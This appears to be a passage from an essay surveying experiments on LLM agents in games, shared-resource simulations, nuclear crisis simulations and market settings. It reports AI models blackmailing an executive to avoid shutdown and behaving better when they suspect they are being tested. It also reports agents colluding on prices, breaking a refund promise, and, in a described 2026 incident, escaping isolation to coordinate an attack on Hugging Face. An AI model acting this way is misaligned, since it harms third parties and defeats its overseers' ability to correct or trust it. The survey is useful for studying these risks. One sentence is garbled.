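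Models with similar abilities can behave very differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered mostly small, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and varied the chance that each match would end. When a match was likely to end soon, Google's Gemini nearly always defected, which is the best strategy in theory. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and lost heavily to players that exploited it. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving.

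More reasoning may make cooperation less likely. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models points to keep or put into a shared pool, which doubled the points and divided them equally among the players. GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, contributed 20 percent. Across several companies' models, the reasoning versions also punished unfair behaviour less often.

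The last result suggests that a more calculating bystander might be less likely to help humans. But most of the games were played only once, and in a single round a player earns the most by contributing nothing. A calculating mind that expected to meet the others again would have more reason to cooperate.

Wording also changes the results. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models and the Role of Game Structure versus Contextual Framing*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) kept the payoffs the same but framed the games as a conversation between friends, a business deal or a diplomatic negotiation. GPT-3.5's choices depended strongly on the story, while GPT-4's depended more on the payoffs. People's choices also change with context, as in List's dictator games, but it is hard to attribute a stable motive to a model whose choice changes with the story.

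In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes set up groups of 12 agents, all copies of the same language model. Each agent could see how generous another had been to others and could give it resources, and the recipient got twice what the giver gave up. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents learned from their strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became increasingly generous, but groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Seeing each other's reputations was therefore not enough to make agents cooperate. The experiment included no weaker outsiders, so it does not show whether agents that were generous to one another would have been generous to humans.

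### Agents that can run out of food

Shared resources are harder for agents to manage than a single exchange. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues asked groups of five agents to share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that overuse would ruin. Even with the best model, fewer than 54 percent of the groups kept the resource going. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when their instructions prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The agents did not aim to harm each other, but many groups still ruined a resource they all needed. An industrial race among advanced minds might ruin Earth in a similar way.

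Masumori and Ikegami (2025) varied abundance more directly in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* Their agents, run on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, moved around a grid, gathered energy and died if it ran out. They could also share energy, reproduce or attack one another, and had no instructions to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. Under extreme scarcity, some killed others for energy, and the strongest models attacked in more than 80 percent of cases.

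This is the clearest experimental support for the view that abundance makes AI agents more peaceful. But the agents also used their surplus to reproduce, which would eventually make energy scarce again.

### Simulated crises

In some simulations, fear of a rival produced more violence than scarcity did. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one intended for the battlefield) in about 95 percent of them. No model surrendered or gave in completely, however badly it was losing. The models tried to predict each other's moves, and sometimes said one thing and did another. Newer versions of all three have since come out.

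In an earlier simulation, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to be helpful and safe. This later training therefore made a large difference to how a model used force, which is a difference in values more than in incentives.

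Neither simulation shows what a model would do with real weapons. The models may have treated the crisis as a story, and countries in stories about nuclear crises rarely back down quietly. Both sides were also strong enough to hurt each other, whereas humans would be too weak to hurt a far more advanced mind.

### When the victim is weaker

In an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, one model exploited its competitors and a customer without using force. The company gave several models competing vending machines to run and told them to make as much money as they could. Its report *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. When one of them ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a markup of about 75 percent. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided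 not to pay it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found something similar in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, and they settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents earned more by not undercutting each other than by competing for customers, who were the weaker outside party.

AI models will also threaten people who are about to replace them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The designers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The motive was F, the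 removal of a threat, since the executive owned nothing that the model wanted.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably being evaluated. Anthropic has since reported much better results from newer Claude models, but these models also recognize tests more often. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model would act when it thought nobody was watching, the situation that matters most for reputation.

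In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack during a cybersecurity test, breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August 2026. The test's designers had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, and hundreds joined the attack. AI agents can therefore act together against a third party without any person organizing them.

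METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored, and less by a wish to steal the answers. They do not appear to have had a quarrel with Hugging Face or wanted to hurt it. Hugging Face had something that seemed useful for their task, as the biosphere does for the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But the agents all belonged to one company and were taking the same test, so they had much less to disagree about than advanced minds with separate property and competing aims would have.
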